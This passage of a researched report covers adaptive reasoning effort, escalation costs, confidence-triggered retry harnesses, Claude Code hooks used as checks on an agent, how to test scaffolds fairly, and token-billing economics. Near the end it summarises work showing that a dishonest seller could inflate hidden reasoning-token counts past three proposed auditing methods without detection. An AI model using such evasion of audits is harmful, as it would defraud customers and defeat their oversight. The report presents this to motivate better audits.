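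This is unsurprising given the experiments by Barkan and colleagues, in which models overestimated their chances of success before starting programming tasks. Choosing a level is harder, because the model has to predict its success at several levels instead of one. The models also made the choice at low effort in a one-line reply, so a longer assessment might work better. The result is weak evidence about adaptive thinking, where the model can adjust its effort as it learns more about the task.

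Sun and colleagues also calculated how well a perfect selector would do if it picked, for each task, the lowest effort level whose recorded run succeeded. The gap between this selector and the models' own choices looks large, but part of it can't be closed because the perfect selector also benefits from luck. If a task has a 50% chance of success at each of five levels, at least one of five runs will succeed 97% of the time, but a selector that has to choose before seeing the results can't do better than 50%.

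### When escalation saves money

Escalation avoids the forecast, because the system pays for high effort only after a low-effort attempt has failed a check. (Sun and colleagues call their version "naïve laddering".)

Let a low-effort run cost *L* and a high-effort run cost *H*, and let *p* be the chance that the low-effort run succeeds. Every task incurs the first cost, and a share 1 − *p* of them also incurs the second:

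*Cost of escalation = L + (1 − p) × H*

Always using high effort costs *H*. Escalation is cheaper when *L* + (1 − *p*) × *H* < *H*, which simplifies to:

*p > L ÷ H*

GPT-5.6-sol averaged $0.27 per task at low effort and $1.24 at high effort on SWE-Bench Pro, so escalating from low to high effort breaks even when low effort succeeds on about 22% of tasks. If low effort succeeds on 60% of tasks, escalation costs $0.27 + 0.4 × $1.24 = $0.77 per task, 38% less than starting at high effort. If it succeeds on only 10%, escalation costs $1.39 per task, or 12% more.

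The rule assumes that a reliable verifier is available at no cost. A check that costs $0.10 per task raises the break-even point to 30%. The rule also assumes that a run costs the same whether it succeeds or fails, but failed attempts tend to be more expensive. Suppose a low-effort run costs $0.27 when it succeeds and $0.60 when it fails, and that high effort would cost $1.24 on the tasks that low effort can solve. Escalation then pays only if:

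*0.27p + 0.60(1 − p) < 1.24p*

This gives a break-even point of 38%.

Sun and colleagues' results show the difference. On Terminal-Bench, sol succeeded on 76% of tasks at low effort, and on tasks it solved at every effort level, xhigh cost 2.5 times as much as low. The simple rule predicts a saving of about 37%, but the measured saving was 17.4%. A developer should therefore estimate the saving from complete logs, including failed runs, instead of from the average cost of successful runs.

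### What escalation achieved

Sun and colleagues didn't run escalation live. They calculated what it would have cost and achieved from their recorded runs, starting at each model's lowest reasoning level and retrying once at its highest. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-sol's success rate was 83.0% at xhigh alone and 88.6% with escalation, at 17.4% lower cost. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 76.1% to 83.0%, and Kimi K3 from 73.0% to 84.3%. Escalation was cheaper for only four of the eight models, or five if the cost of waiting counts:

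| Escalation compared with the top level, Terminal-Bench | API cost | API cost and waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | −30.5% | −19.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | −17.4% | −26.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −8.7% | −18.1% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | −4.8% | −19.5% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | +8.2% | −5.1% |
| Inkling | +11.5% | +7.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | +38.8% | +20.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +88.3% | +54.2% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash's bill rose by 88%, so a first try at low effort must have cost, on average, at least 88% as much as a max-effort run.

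On the other benchmarks, the median saving in API cost was 25.3% for AIME, 41.5% for GPQA and 15.5% for the corrected SWE-Bench Pro. The first two figures have little practical meaning because the verifier was the answer key, and a user who had the answer key would have no reason to ask the question. GPQA is also multiple choice, so a model that learns its first answer was wrong gets a second guess among four options. The programming results are closer to real use because developers often have tests, although theirs may be less thorough than a benchmark's.

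Escalation was guaranteed to match or beat the top level's success rate for every model on every benchmark, because it keeps every success from the first run and adds every success from the second. The fixed setting gets only one attempt, so some of the improvement comes from trying twice. The comparison also favours escalation when the top level isn't the best one. GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 Terminal-Bench tasks at high effort, 73 at xhigh (the top level) and 78 with escalation, so escalation gained about five tasks over the top level but only about two over the best fixed level.

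A fairer comparison gives every policy a second attempt. Sun and colleagues did this with the DeepSWE runs, where "high" in this table means xhigh, or max for GLM-5.2:

| Success rate and cost per task | Low, then low | Low, then high | High, then high | Cost of each extra success from starting high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 2.8%, $0.03 | 57.1%, $0.31 | 70.6%, $0.43 | $0.87 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 34.7%, $0.61 | 64.6%, $1.69 | 72.0%, $2.38 | $9 |
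| GLM-5.2 | 52.7%, $4.78 | 57.5%, $5.50 | 61.5%, $6.14 | $16 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.6%, $1.69 | 76.8%, $3.80 | 79.9%, $6.04 | $73 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8%, $3.81 | 59.0%, $10.99 | 64.2%, $17.61 | $127 |

(The last column divides the difference in cost between the two policies before it by the difference in success rate.)

Escalation beats two low-effort attempts for every model, so its advantage doesn't come only from having a second try. Two high-effort attempts succeed even more often. With luna, starting at high effort costs 87 cents for each additional task solved, which is worthwhile for almost anyone. With Sonnet, it costs $127, which makes sense only if a solved task is worth more than that.

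An imperfect verifier can erase these gains. Suppose low effort solves 60 of 100 tasks and the verifier wrongly accepts ten of the 40 failures, so those ten are never retried at high effort. If high effort would have solved half of them, the system loses five tasks, about as much as sol gained from escalation on Terminal-Bench. Wrong rejections are less harmful, but they trigger an unnecessary second run and may replace a good answer with a bad one. Without an outside check, the system has to rely on the model's own confidence, and escalation works only as well as that confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

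### A trained selector for each step

A single effort level doesn't suit every step of an agent task, since opening a web page takes less thought than working out why a payment failed. Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, trained a separate small model, with 1.7 billion parameters, that sets the agent's effort to low, medium or high before every step. The model reads the task and everything that has happened so far, then writes a short rationale before choosing a level.

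The hard part is finding out how much effort a step really needed. Trying every combination of levels would take far too long, because a task with 20 steps and three levels has about 3.5 billion of them. ARES gets its training examples in four stages:

1. The agent solves each training task several times at high effort, and the shortest successful run becomes the reference.
2. At each step of that run, the agent tries again three times at each level, from the same history.
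3. The label for the step is the lowest level that reproduces the reference action in a majority of the tries. If no level does, the step is discarded.
4. A stronger model writes a rationale of three to five sentences for each label, and the selector learns to produce both.

For a tool call, reproducing the action means using the same tool with the same key details. For a web search, another model judges whether the two queries mean the same thing.

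These labels can set the effort level too high, because an action that differs from the reference can be just as good. The majority rule can also set the level too low. A level that gives the right action 90% of the time will pass the test 97% of the time, but a task that needs all 20 of its steps to be right would succeed only 12% of the time at that level. Agents can often recover from a mistake, so the real loss would be smaller.

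Treating each step separately gives the selector no practice at recovering from its own poor choices, so Yang and colleagues explored a further stage of reinforcement learning on whole tasks. A successful run earns 5 points, minus a penalty for the effort it used. A failed run has no effort penalty, so using less effort on a failed run earns nothing extra. This avoids the problem described earlier, where a length penalty taught models to give up.

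The agent, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, had a success rate nearly 20 points lower when it always used low effort than when it always used high effort. On TAU-Bench, a test of agents that use tools, the selector cut reasoning tokens by 52.7% compared with constant high effort, and success rose slightly. This was the largest saving in ARES, which also covers web browsing and research tasks.

The saving on the whole bill may be much smaller. In the DeepSWE runs that Sun and colleagues analysed, input made up 69% to 91% of the API cost and reasoning at most 15%. Halving the reasoning in such a system would save less than 8% of the bill, unless it also reduced the number of steps. The selector also adds to the bill, because it reads the history and writes a rationale at every step.

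Changing the effort level partway through a task can also raise the price of the input. Companies use a prompt cache to store a model's work on earlier text, and they charge less for reusing it. To reuse the cache, ARES changes the effort level of one model instead of switching between models. But on Claude, the effort level is part of the prompt, so changing the main setting between requests can discard the cache. In an example from Anthropic, changing from medium to low made the system process 3,546 cached tokens again.

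Newer interfaces let developers change the effort level without losing the cache. Several recent Claude models accept a change attached to a single message. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can do the same on GPT-6 by adding an update to the conversation and leaving the original setting unchanged. A developer who builds a selector for one of these models should use that method, and should compare the total cost, including the selector, with the cost of the best fixed level.

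## Building and testing a scaffold or plugin

A developer without access to a model's weights can still change what the model reads, how many attempts it makes, who reviews the result, and which checks run before or after an action. They can write a scaffold that does all this, or package parts of it as a plugin for an existing agent such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

A saved instruction to run the tests before finishing works only if the model follows it. For a model that notices problems but doesn't act on them, a program that automatically runs the tests every time the model finishes is safer.

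### What a plugin can observe and change

Anthropic's *Plugins reference* lists the parts that a Claude Code plugin can contain. These are the most useful ones for monitoring and control:

| Part | What it observes | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Skill (saved instructions) | Nothing by itself | What Claude reads when the skill is relevant or the user calls it |
| Subagent (a helper with its own instructions) | The task Claude gives it | Its own model, effort level, tools and maximum number of turns |
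| Hook before a tool call | The action Claude is about to take | Can block the action |
| Hook after a tool call | The action and whether it succeeded | Can run a check and send Claude the result |
| Hook when Claude finishes responding | The end of the turn | Can run a final check and send Claude back to work |
| Tool server | The requests Claude sends to it | Gives Claude new tools, such as a database search |
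| Monitor | The output of a background command | Sends Claude each new line, such as an error in a log |

A hook is an automatic check tied to an event. According to Anthropic, Claude Code passes the hook a description of the event, and the hook can return a decision. The check can be an ordinary program, a single question to a language model, or a second agent with its own tools. A hook can block one action or, according to an earlier version of Anthropic's documentation, end the whole run.

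These parts work with finished actions, stated confidence and outside checks, so most of the methods for stopping reasoning midway are out of reach.

A programming plugin might combine these parts, starting with a hook that runs a quick syntax check after each edit. Another hook runs the full tests when Claude finishes and returns any failures, but at most twice, so that Claude doesn't keep running forever if it can't fix one. A skill includes instructions for Claude to record a numerical confidence score and a reason before the tests run, and the test hook saves the score next to the result. After a few hundred tasks, the developer can calculate how well the scores separate good changes from bad ones, and then send only the doubtful changes to a reviewer subagent that runs at high effort and can't edit files.

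Plugins also take up context when nobody is using them. Anthropic notes that the name and description of every skill and subagent that Claude can call on its own are in its context on every turn. If 40 of them take 100 tokens each, an agent that makes 25 calls to the model reads 100,000 extra tokens per task, although prompt caching makes most of these cheaper. An installed plugin can run code with the user's privileges, so it is worth reading before installing.

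### A harness that retries when confidence is low

Cao and colleagues built a harness that uses the feeling of knowing (the model's confidence before solving) and the judgment of learning (its confidence afterwards) to decide when to try again. It works in five steps:

1. **Diagnose the model.** The model attempts 100 problems that don't appear in the later tests. The harness records both scores and whether each answer was right. To pass, the scores need an AUROC of at least 0.60 and an expected calibration error of at most 0.15. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only one of nine models that passed on every measure, so the main experiments use it alone.
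2. **Fit a retry rule.** A support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between two groups of points, learns which combinations of the two scores go with right answers. A further adjustment turns its output into a probability.
3. **Solve.** On a new problem, the model gives its feeling of knowing, then an answer and its judgment of learning. If the rule estimates a high enough chance that the answer is right (70% in the component tests), the harness returns it.
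4. **Retry with brief feedback.** Otherwise the model tries again, up to four attempts in total. It sees its earlier answers, its confidence in each and the reason it gave, with an instruction to use a different method. It doesn't see its earlier reasoning, which might lead it to repeat the same mistake.
5. **Select an answer.** If there are several attempts, a separate call to the model reads their answers and reasoning in random order and picks one by number. It can't write a new answer, because models given that freedom often produced a wrong answer that none of the attempts had reached.

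The selector doesn't receive the confidence scores. Scores for different attempts at the same problem were nearly identical, with a median standard deviation of 0.048, compared with 0.270 across problems. They could show which problems needed more work, but they were little help in choosing between attempts.

One test question asked for the present-day Vietnamese province where the Ming general Mu Sheng suffered his first major defeat. Sonnet's feeling of knowing was 0.30 and its judgment of learning was 0.18, so the harness used all four attempts. Each gave a different province, and the selector picked the right one, Nam Dinh. On an easy programming problem, the feeling of knowing was also 0.30, but the judgment of learning was 0.99, and the harness stopped after one correct attempt.

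The fitted rule may be more complex than necessary. Cao and colleagues compared 134 versions of the classifier for each model on only 100 problems, and choosing the best of so many versions on so little data tends to overstate its performance. For Sonnet, the best rule had an AUROC of 0.757, compared with 0.745 for the judgment of learning alone. A developer could reasonably start with a threshold on the judgment of learning and add the rest of the rule only if a larger test shows a benefit.

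Like a simple confidence threshold, the rule retries a problem the model can't solve until all four attempts are used. A developer who pays for each attempt may want to stop earlier, for example when two attempts in a row have very low confidence and give different answers.

### What the harness gained and what it cost

Cao and colleagues tested the harness on 1,859 questions from three benchmarks: HLE-Verified (expert-level science and mathematics), LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) and R-Bench-V (problems with images). They compared it with four other methods that use more computation with the same model. Self-Refine has the model criticise and revise its own answer, and budget forcing makes it reason for longer. The other two methods make four attempts at every question. One then has a separate scoring model pick an attempt, and the other has a language model read all four and give a final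 answer.

| Method | Accuracy | Average attempts | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 48.3% | 1.0 | $0.29 |
| Self-Refine | 52.4% | 1.5 | $0.45 |
| Budget forcing | 51.5% | 1.0 | $0.67 |
| Four attempts, scoring model | 49.8% | 4.0 | $1.32 |
| Four attempts, language model | 53.7% | 4.0 | $1.42 |
| Harness | 56.9% | 2.4 | $0.78 |

The harness was more accurate than either method that made four attempts, at little more than half the cost. Compared with a single attempt, it cost 49 cents more per question and got 8.6 more questions right per hundred, so each additional right answer cost about $5.70. The harness would lose money if a right answer were worth $1, as in the first section, but would be clearly worthwhile at $10. Self-Refine's additional right answers were cheaper, at about $3.90 each, so it could be the better choice for values between $1 and $10.

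The gains were uneven. Accuracy rose from 48.0% to 60.0% on HLE-Verified, from 74.3% to 84.3% on LiveCodeBench and from 36.1% to 41.1% on R-Bench-V. Hard programming problems improved most, from 55.0% to 74.6%, while easy ones slipped from 95.4% to 94.7%. That drop amounts to at most two or three questions and could be chance, but accuracy also fell from 67% to 64% on the questions where Sonnet's first attempt had high confidence. When the first answer is usually right, a retry can rarely improve it and may replace it with a wrong one.

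The comparisons with public leaderboards are out of date, since they come from April 2026, when the top entries included GPT-5.2, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. They also overstate the harness's contribution. On R-Bench-V, Sonnet had already beaten the leading entry's score of 27.9% with a single attempt.

### How much of the gain comes from confidence

More attempts, a good selector and a different prompt could all raise accuracy without any help from confidence. Cao and colleagues tried to separate these by changing one component at a time on 100 questions:

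| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single attempt | 44.0% |
| Full harness | 47.0% |
| Same number of retries, chosen at random | 45.7% |
| Four attempts with no feedback | 45.0% |
| Feedback that includes all the earlier reasoning | 40.0% |
| Selecting the attempt with the highest confidence | 44.0% |

The full harness scored highest, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 37% to 57%, which includes the scores in all the other rows. It beat random retries by only about one question. The table therefore can't show that confidence caused the improvement, and the full test of 1,859 questions didn't include a comparison with random retries.

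The data on early stopping are more convincing. When the harness stopped after one attempt, that attempt was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 42.6% for random stopping, which is close to Sonnet's overall accuracy. So the confidence scores identified questions that needed no further work, which saves money even if the retries are no better than random ones.

On HLE-Verified, the harness averaged 1.4 attempts per question, so it retried at most 40% of the questions. Yet at least one of its attempts was right on 64% of questions, compared with 63% when every question got four independent attempts. The feedback may be remarkably effective, or the harness's first attempt, which has a different prompt, may already have been better than the plain single attempt. Scoring the harness's first attempts separately would distinguish between these explanations.

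The full test also didn't include Sonnet at a higher effort level, which is the first thing most customers would try. It covered one model on questions with fixed answers, so the gain may not carry over to long agent tasks.

### Checking the plan, the trace or each step

Three other scaffolds rely less on a single confidence score. *Think²* (Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma, 2026) changes only the prompt, which instructs the model to plan, monitor its work and then evaluate the result. *Meta-R1* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) adds a small second model that monitors the reasoning and inserts advice. Socratic Self-Refine, or *SSR* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), has the model solve each step of its reasoning again to find the weakest one.

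| Scaffold | Clearest gain | Main failure or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Think² | Llama-3-8B found and fixed more errors: 52.9% → 68.1% | Its accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 80.7% to 69.6% |
| Meta-R1 | 24% to 33% fewer tokens | Needs control over the model's reasoning as it runs |
| SSR | GPT-5-mini on AIME 2025: 37.0% → 62.0% | High cost, small gain with GPT-5 |

The Think² prompt is the easiest of the three to try, but its effect depended a lot on the model. On the grade-school problems, Llama got worse with the prompt, while Qwen3-8B, which already reasons before answering, stayed at about 91.7% accuracy. Elenjical and colleagues suggest that the extra structure distracted Llama, which isn't a reasoning model. This agrees with the earlier finding that prescribed reasoning steps helped strong models and hurt weak ones. Llama did improve on CorrectBench, the error-correction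 test in the table, but the gain is less impressive given that an ordinary instruction to think step by step reached 75.0%.

Elenjical and colleagues also tried using the long prompt only where it was needed. The same model first labelled each question "fast" or "slow", and fast questions got the standard prompt. This raised Qwen's accuracy at predicting the output of programs from 55.9% to 57.9%. But Llama's score on CorrectBench fell from 68.1% to 57.3%, probably because the model mistook short questions for easy ones. After labelling a question "fast", the model could not switch to the long prompt, which escalation would have allowed.

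Meta-R1's second model first lists the problem's givens and goal and estimates its difficulty, which sets a limit on the reasoning. While the main model works, software counts two groups of words. A high share of words such as "therefore" and "calculate" prompts a check for factual errors, and a high share of words such as "wait" and "maybe" prompts a check for loops or aimless changes of approach. If the second model confirms a problem, the software inserts its advice into the trace. Checks also run at regular intervals in case the word counts miss a problem.

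Meta-R1 raised the average accuracy of two DeepSeek models by between 0.8 and 3.0 percentage points on three mathematics benchmarks. The advertised gain of "up to 27.3%" is the relative improvement over the weakest competing method on a single contest, where Meta-R1 scored 70.0% and the other method 55.0%. Removing the monitoring stage lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on grade-school problems and 0.7 points on MATH-500, so monitoring seems to help a little.

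SSR needs only ordinary access to a model. It splits a finished solution into small questions and answers, then has the model answer each question several more times. In one example, the solution wrongly factors *x*² − 13*x* + 24 as (*x* − 3)(*x* − 8). Repeated attempts at that step give several different factorisations, so the step gets low confidence. SSR takes the most common answer to the step with the lowest confidence and prompts the model to revise the whole solution using that answer. The version in the table first checks the overall plan, and uses the step-by-step method only when an ordinary self-review finds no mistakes.

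GPT-5-mini ran at low effort on AIME, so a higher effort level might have improved its accuracy about as much as SSR did. With GPT-5 at medium effort, SSR raised accuracy on 915 difficult mathematics questions from 28.0% to 29.6%, a difference of 15 questions that could be due to chance. Ordinary Self-Refine lowered it to 26.6%. With the weaker GPT-4.1-nano, the same version of SSR raised accuracy by about a point on one mathematics benchmark and lowered it slightly on AIME 2025. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that checking every step takes substantially more computation than ordinary revision.

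### What a small user test can't establish

Elenjical and colleagues also asked volunteers at their institute to compare Qwen's responses. Each volunteer read ten pairs without knowing which response came from the plan–monitor–evaluate prompt and which came from a simpler one. Across 580 pairs, the volunteers found the plan–monitor–evaluate response more trustworthy 84% of the time, excluding ties.

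This shows that the volunteers liked the structured responses, but not that the responses were more reliable. The structured prompt led to errors in 24 cases and the simpler prompts in 43, so at least 88% of the pairs contained no error. Most of the preference must therefore come from how the responses read. Hiding the name of the prompt doesn't help much if one response visibly plans and checks its work and the other doesn't.

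The paper also reports that 12 of 24 errors were corrected with the structured prompt, compared with seven of 43 with the simpler prompts. But those 43 errors came from three prompts. With step-by-step prompting alone, three of 12 were corrected. If the structured and step-by-step prompts were equally good, a gap between them at least this large would occur by chance about 28% of the time.

The 580 pairs are also weaker evidence than if a different person had judged each one, because about 58 people judged ten each and one person's judgments aren't independent. All the volunteers came from one institute, and the questions took no special expertise to check.

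A researcher could test whether a scaffold helps its users by giving them answers that are sometimes wrong and asking them to accept or reject each one. The researcher would measure the share of wrong answers they accept, the share of right answers they reject, and the time they take. Responses that sound careful could easily earn more trust while leading users to accept more wrong answers.

### A fair test of a scaffold

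The following procedure works for a scaffold, a plugin or a file of saved instructions:

1. **Keep everything else the same.** Use one version of the model, with the same tools and time limits, and make sure that it can't look up the solutions.
2. **Match the spending.** Count the confidence prompts, failed attempts, reviewers and any text the plugin adds to each call. Then give the simple alternatives the same average budget. The harness above costs as much as 2.7 single attempts, so a fair competitor would make two or three attempts and select one.
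3. **Include simple alternatives.** At a minimum, compare the scaffold with the plain model, with plain retries that use the same selector, and with the same model at a higher effort level.
4. **Remove the main idea and keep the rest.** For a scaffold that retries on low confidence, retry the same number of questions at random.
5. **Use fresh problems.** Adjust the prompts and thresholds on one set of tasks, then stop changing them and test on another. Recent tasks from the developer's own work are a good choice, because the model is less likely to have seen the answers in training.
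6. **Hide the versions from the grader.** Where people or another model judge the results, remove anything that shows which version produced them.
7. **Report losses as well as gains.** Count the tasks that only the plain model solved, and look at easy tasks separately.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) provides an example of step 4. In its self-reflection method, the model generates several candidate answers, reflects on them and writes a revised one. The control keeps the candidates but omits the reflections, so any difference between the two comes from the reflection rather than from the extra candidates. The results suggested that reflection may even reduce accuracy on questions that require combining several facts.

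For a saved instruction file, the equivalent control is a file of about the same length containing ordinary project information and none of the advice under test. Anyone who installs a shared plugin should treat it as untested until it has passed a comparison on their own model, because the same prompt left Qwen's accuracy unchanged and lowered Llama's by 11 points.

### How many tasks the test needs

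Suppose the plain model solves 50% of tasks and the scaffold 55%. If each version gets its own random set of tasks, the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level is:

*Tasks per version = 7.85 × [0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45] ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,560*

That is about 1,600 tasks per version, or more than 3,000 runs. (The 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and chance of detection.)

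Running both versions on the same tasks usually needs far fewer. Imagine these results on 1,000 tasks:

| | Scaffold succeeds | Scaffold fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain model succeeds** | 450 | 50 |
| **Plain model fails** | 100 | 400 |

The two versions had the same result on 850 tasks, so those tasks don't show which version is better. The difference comes entirely from the other 150, where the scaffold succeeded on 100 that the other version failed and failed on 50 that the other version solved. If the versions ran on separate sets of tasks, one could get more of the easy ones by chance. Pairing removes this source of error, and in this example it cuts the standard error of the difference from 2.2 percentage points to 1.2.

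The number of tasks needed then depends on how often the two versions have different results:

*Tasks ≈ 7.85 × share of tasks with different results ÷ (difference in accuracy)²*

| Share with different results | Tasks needed to detect 50% → 55% | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 310 | 630 |
| 15% | 470 | 940 |
| 25% | 790 | 1,570 |
| 50% | 1,570 | 3,140 |

In the last row, the two versions' results are unrelated, so pairing has no benefit. A developer can estimate the share of tasks on which the versions' results will differ before the main test by running the plain model twice on about 100 tasks. If the two runs differ on 20% of them, the scaffold's results will probably differ from the plain model's at least that often.

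By this standard, the 8.6-point gain that Cao and colleagues found on 1,859 questions is far too large to be chance. The 1.3-point lead over random retries could be chance, because the component test had only 100 questions. If the two versions had different results on 15% of questions, confirming a lead that size would take about 7,000 questions.

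## Developers' incentives and the effect on safety

When a model stops wasting computation, either the company that sells it or the customer may keep the savings, depending on how the customer pays. Pricing therefore affects how much companies gain by improving self-monitoring. Some safety researchers hope that commercial work on self-monitoring will also make models safer.

### Who keeps the savings

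Suppose a customer uses a million output tokens a month, and better self-monitoring would remove 30% of them without changing any answers. In this table, the subscription fee and the seller's cost of $10 per million tokens are made up. The price of $30 per million tokens is the one OpenAI listed for GPT-5.5 in September 2026, according to *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026).

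| | Customer pays | Seller's cost | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription, before | $20 | $10 | $10 |
| Flat subscription, 30% fewer tokens | $20 | $7 | $13 |
| Billing by the token, before | $30 | $10 | $20 |
| Billing by the token, 30% fewer tokens | $21 | $7 | $14 |

With the subscription, the seller keeps the whole $3 saving. With billing by the token, the customer saves $9 and the seller's profit falls by $6, even though the model has improved.

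A seller that bills by the token can still make up the lost profit. If its servers are full and other customers are waiting, it can sell them the 300,000 freed tokens and restore its profit to $20. If it has spare capacity, the lower bill may lead the customer to send more work. But each task earns 30% less, so the customer would have to send 43% more tasks to restore the profit.

Competition can also change the calculation. Suppose the efficient model would certainly keep the customer and earn $14, while the wasteful one would earn $20 unless the customer left for a rival. The efficient model earns more on average if the risk of losing the customer is above 30%.

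The seller can also raise its price. At $42.86 per million tokens, the customer would pay the same $30 for the same work, and the seller would make $23. An efficient model can therefore have a high price per token and still be good value, but customers will notice only if they compare the cost of whole tasks.

A flat fee rewards the seller for removing any reasoning, useful or not. In the table, cutting 30% of the tokens raises total profit even if the answers get worse, as long as fewer than 23% of subscribers cancel. Usage limits complicate this, because a subscriber who regularly reaches the limit will use the saved tokens for more work, so the subscriber gets the benefit and the seller's cost stays about the same.

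Some products charge only for input. OpenAI's Decisions API, which opened for public testing in October 2026, estimates the probability that a condition holds, picks from a list of options or gives a score. It costs $0.10 per million input tokens and output is free, according to 凤凰网's *ChatGPT版Jev来了，一口气四连更* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI therefore pays for any unnecessary output.

The potential savings are largest on single questions. In *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), reasoning accounted for a median of 94.7% of the spending on generated tokens in runs with reasoning turned on. For GPT-5.5 on GPQA Diamond, the share rose from 76.7% at high effort to 85.5% at xhigh. Developers can save less on long agent tasks, because most of the cost comes from input tokens.

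### Why buyers can't judge the effort they paid for

Sun and colleagues describe reasoning effort as a credence good, the economists' term for a service whose value the buyer can't judge even after receiving it. For example, if a mechanic replaces a part and the car runs well, the owner still doesn't know whether the old part would have lasted another year. Similarly, a customer whose task succeeds at xhigh effort doesn't learn whether low effort would have been enough.

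The company that sells a model's reasoning also trains the model that decides how much reasoning to do, sets the default effort level and counts the tokens. It has a reason to supply too much reasoning when it bills by the token and too little when it charges a flat fee. If it hides the reasoning, it could also charge for tokens the model never generated. Even without bad intentions, a company that trains mainly for accuracy may end up with a model that overthinks, and billing by the token gives it less reason to fix that.

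Large buyers can partly solve the problem by testing whether low effort is good enough. GPT-5.6-sol cost Sun and colleagues $0.27 per software task at low effort. At that price, rerunning 200 tasks already completed at xhigh effort would cost about $54. If low effort proved good enough, switching to it would save $0.97 per task and cover the cost of the test after 56 more tasks. Testing doesn't help someone with a single task, because they already have their answer by the time they can compare the two settings.

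Even a careful test can leave a buyer unsure whether an effort setting works as documented. In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 the 30 problems of AIME 2026 five times under each of two settings, one that requested high effort and one that left the effort level out. Anthropic's documentation gave high as the default, so the two should have behaved alike. Calls that requested high effort cost 8.0 cents on average and calls that left it out cost 7.0 cents, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.2 to 2.0 cents. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 139 and 137 right answers out of 150.

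Chance could still explain the gap, and so could the order of the calls, since Moon always queued the explicit request first. Costs also varied widely within each setting. The median explicit request cost 4 cents, and the most expensive cost 59 cents. A customer with a few dozen requests could hardly tell whether a change in the bill came from the setting, the problems or chance.

### When the cheaper model costs more

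List prices are a poor guide to what a task will cost. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the list prices of eight reasoning models with their actual cost on the same tasks. In the first version, from March, the model with the lower list price cost more in total in 55 of 252 comparisons, or 21.8%. In the May revision, which covers 12 sets of tasks instead of nine, this happened in 32% of 336 comparisons.

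A model with a lower list price can cost more to use if it generates more reasoning tokens. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both solved one AIME problem by similar methods, with written solutions of about the same length, but GPT-5.2 used 461 reasoning tokens and Gemini used 11,749. Including the written solutions, GPT-5.2's 1,023 output tokens cost 1.4 cents at $14 per million, and Gemini's 12,335 cost 3.7 cents at $3 per million. Over the nine original sets of tasks, Gemini cost $643 and GPT-5.2 cost $527, even though Gemini's list price was 78% lower.

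Chen and colleagues tested whether reasoning caused the reversals by recalculating every bill without the reasoning tokens. The average number of reversals per set of tasks fell from 6.1 to 1.8 out of 28 pairs of models. Reasoning length is also hard to predict for a single request. When they repeated the same question to the same model, the number of reasoning tokens varied by a factor of up to 9.7.

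The study doesn't show that the more expensive models wasted their tokens. As Moon points out, it ran each model at only one reasoning setting and analysed cost separately from quality. Some of the extra reasoning may have produced better answers, and a lower setting might have removed some of the reversals. The "list price" is also a rough measure, because it adds the prices of a million input tokens and a million output tokens.

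Cost per right answer is a more useful measure. In Moon's tests on AIME 2026, with no effort level specified, GPT-5.6 Terra cost 2.5 cents per right answer, Claude Sonnet 5 cost 7.7 cents and Claude Fable 5 cost 21.6 cents. Fable solved all 30 problems and Terra solved 28, with one attempt at each, so the difference between their scores could easily be due to chance. If the difference is real, each extra right answer from Fable cost about $2.90, which would be worth paying for some customers but not for others.

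If customers compare only list prices, a seller gains little from a more efficient model and may do better by selling many cheap tokens. Customers who compare the cost of finished tasks have a reason to buy the more efficient model, so public figures for cost per task strengthen developers' incentive to improve a model's control over its own reasoning.

### Auditing reasoning that customers can't see

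Customers billed for hidden reasoning normally have to trust the seller's token count. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) argues that outsiders should audit such services. It raises the same concern about hidden calls to other models and tools, where a company might overstate the number of calls or use a cheaper model than it advertised.

Researchers have proposed several ways to audit the token count. In *CoIn* (2025), the seller records the hidden reasoning with a cryptographic method that stops it from changing the record later. An independent auditor samples parts of the record and checks that they fit together and relate to the answer. The customer never sees the reasoning, so the seller can keep it from competitors. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) instead uses the question and answer to estimate how long the reasoning should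 have been, and flags bills that are far from the estimate.

Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Inflation*, showed that a dishonest seller could defeat both methods, along with a third that looks for statistical irregularities in the reported counts. All three are vulnerable because the seller supplies the evidence. A record can look like sensible reasoning without being what the model generated, and answers of the same length can follow very different amounts of work. In the least protected case, the seller could inflate the reported count by an average of 1,469% without detection, turning an accurate $100 bill into one of about $1,569.

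Showing customers the full reasoning would reduce the problem but not end it, because the same text can be divided into tokens in more than one way. Hoque and colleagues found that this ambiguity alone allowed overcharging of about 51% to go undetected. They suggest tying each bill to evidence that the seller doesn't control, such as a record from secure hardware, a cryptographic proof that the computation took place, or a third party's rerun of it.

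These experiments show that overcharging is possible, not that any company does it. Even a perfect count would show only whether the model generated the tokens. To learn whether the task needed them, a customer would have to compare the result with one produced at lower effort.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic did

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with a router, a program that chose for each message whether to use a reasoning model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the router broke for part of the first day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He promised to change how the router made its choices, be more open about which model was answering, and make it easier to turn on reasoning by hand.

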